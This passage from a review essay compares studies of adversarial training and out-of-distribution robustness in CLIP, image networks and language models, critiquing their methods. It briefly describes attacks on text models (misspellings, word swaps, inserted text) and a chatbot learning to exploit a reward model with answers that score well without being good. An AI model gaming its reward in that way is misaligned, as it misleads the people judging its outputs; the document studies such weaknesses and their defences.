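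The classification head is probably the other main reason CLIP's results differ from those of the ResNets. The ResNets had a new last layer for each target, which could use whatever the robust features contained, whereas CLIP compares images with fixed sentences. If fine-tuning moves the features for aircraft away from the sentence "This is a photo of an aircraft", accuracy falls even when the features still separate aircraft from everything else. Some of the loss in accuracy may therefore come from misalignment between image and text features rather than from lost information.

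Fitting a new linear head on each target dataset, for both the original and the fine-tuned encoder, would show how much accuracy can be recovered. If the fine-tuned encoder then matched or beat the original CLIP encoder on CIFAR, the disagreement with the 2020 results would mostly come from the head. If it still did worse, fine-tuning would have made the features themselves less general.

### Language models

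Text has no direct counterpart to an imperceptible change in pixel values, because replacing a word is visible. Attackers misspell words, swap in synonyms or insert extra sentences. Some training methods instead make small changes to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a network. Yi and colleagues used this approach in their experiment with BERT.

Early studies of chatbots measured both kinds of robustness without training any models. *On the Robustness of ChatGPT*, from 2023, reports that ChatGPT did better than other models on most adversarial and out-of-distribution tests. The two kinds of robustness went together in that comparison, but a more capable model should do better on both anyway.

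In *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models*, Yang, Tab and colleagues (2024) looked for a correlation between the two kinds of robustness within each of three models: Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mixtral 8x7B. Two of the four test sets contained adversarial text or instructions. The other two, 300 product reviews from the shop Flipkart and 100 medical diagnosis cases, served as out-of-distribution data.

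The study tested two techniques that change the prompts and leave the model's weights alone. The first was designed to resist attacks and has the model inspect its input, clean it up and check its answer. The second has a model rewrite unfamiliar inputs to resemble familiar examples. The study ran each technique on all four test sets to see whether the one designed for attacks also helped with unfamiliar inputs, and vice versa.

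For each model, they plotted adversarial accuracy against out-of-distribution accuracy across the prompting techniques and fitted a line. The slope was about zero for the smaller Llama model, negative for the larger one and positive for Mixtral. They call the slope a correlation coefficient, but a slope does not measure how closely the points follow the line.

The method could not have settled the question. Each test set provided only three or four accuracies, and Yang and colleagues rescaled them so that the lowest became 0 and the highest 1. Mixtral's scores ran from 80.7% to 85.0% on the product reviews and from 37.0% to 60.0% on the medical cases, but rescaling made the two ranges the same size. With 300 reviews, chance moves an accuracy near 80% by about two points either way.

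The two adversarial test sets also gave conflicting results. With no technique applied, the smaller Llama got its best score on one and its worst on the other. One entry in the medical results appears to be a misprint, since it lists 60% accuracy and 16% recall, while the two figures are essentially equal everywhere else in that table. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a single benchmark strongly influenced the negative slope and that more tests are needed. Their study is best read as an early attempt that found no consistent relation.

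Later surveys describe the relation differently. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) presents adversarial training as a way to improve out-of-distribution generalisation, and cites FreeLB, which perturbs the input during training and improved generalisation in most of its tests. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) treats adversarial robustness and out-of-distribution generalisation as separate dimensions that may conflict. *aiXamine* (2026), a suite for testing language models, scores the two separately. Running such a suite on many models and holding their ordinary accuracy fixed would produce the kind of survey for text that already exists for images.

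There is now better evidence on adversarial training of language models, though mostly on a narrower question. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) studies models that score text, including search models, which score how relevant a passage is, and reward models, which score a chatbot's answers. An attack succeeds if, for example, it makes an irrelevant passage score higher than a relevant one.

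Training a model against misspellings, inserted text, word swaps chosen with the model's gradients, or small perturbations of its embeddings could improve its performance on the ordinary task. But protection against one kind of attack often failed to carry over to another, and inserted text in particular got past defences built for word swaps. Combining the methods gave the strongest robustness and still improved ordinary performance.

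The gain on ordinary inputs comes partly from how they chose the training strength. They kept only strengths that gave a lower loss on held-out data than training without attacks. This is a sensible way to tune, but it excludes stronger settings that might have reduced accuracy. In the image studies, researchers often trained at strengths well beyond that point.

Their reward-model experiment is closer to a test of distribution shift. A chatbot trained to score highly on a reward model gradually learns to write answers unlike those the reward model was trained on, and some of these score well without being good. The shift is natural because nobody designs the answers as attacks, but it is also adversarial because the chatbot's training searches for high scores. Adversarially trained reward models were harder to exploit and led to better-aligned chatbots. This resembles the earlier theory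 about structured perturbations, since adversarial training covers some of the weaknesses that the later shift exposes.

*Fight Poison with Poison* (2026) reports a large gain under an ordinary change of dataset for a detector of machine-written text trained against rewrites meant to make such text look human. After training on 32 examples from one dataset, the detector reached 87.0% accuracy on another from different sources, while a standard RoBERTa classifier averaged 52.4%, close to guessing. The paper attributes this to the rewrites, which it says stop the detector relying on quirks of one dataset. The detector also regularises its internal representations and differs from RoBERTa in more than the attacks, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of adversarial training.

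### Baselines, shifts and heads

The studies differ in several ways that could each explain why adversarial training helped on bird song and hurt CLIP.

| | Bird song | CLIP | Text scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Image network fine-tuned on bird recordings | Encoder trained on 400 million image-text pairs | Pretrained language models |
| Compared with | Ordinary fine-tuning | Usually the untouched model | Fine-tuning without attacks |
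| Shift | Clear recordings to noisy field recordings, same species | ImageNet or Tiny ImageNet to other datasets and classes | Mainly from one kind of attack to another |
| New head fitted on the target | No | No | No |
| Accuracy on unaltered test inputs | Rose on average | Fell on average | Could rise |

The choice of baseline matters most when interpreting these results. A bird classifier has to be trained, so Heinrich and colleagues compare two ways of fine-tuning. CLIP already works on the target datasets, so the natural baseline is the unchanged model, which puts any fine-tuning at a disadvantage. On average, Fu and colleagues' method has clean accuracy 3.0 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning but 2.1 points lower than unchanged CLIP, while TeCoA has lower clean accuracy than both.

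The tasks differ too. The bird networks are trained on the same species they are tested on in the field, so training that discourages reliance on faint detail in clean recordings can help directly. CLIP's encoder is trained on one set of classes and then tested on others. Fine-tuning a ConvNeXt adversarially on birds from one region, then testing it with a new head on species from another, would be closer to the ResNet experiments of 2020 and would show whether the gain remains when the task changes.
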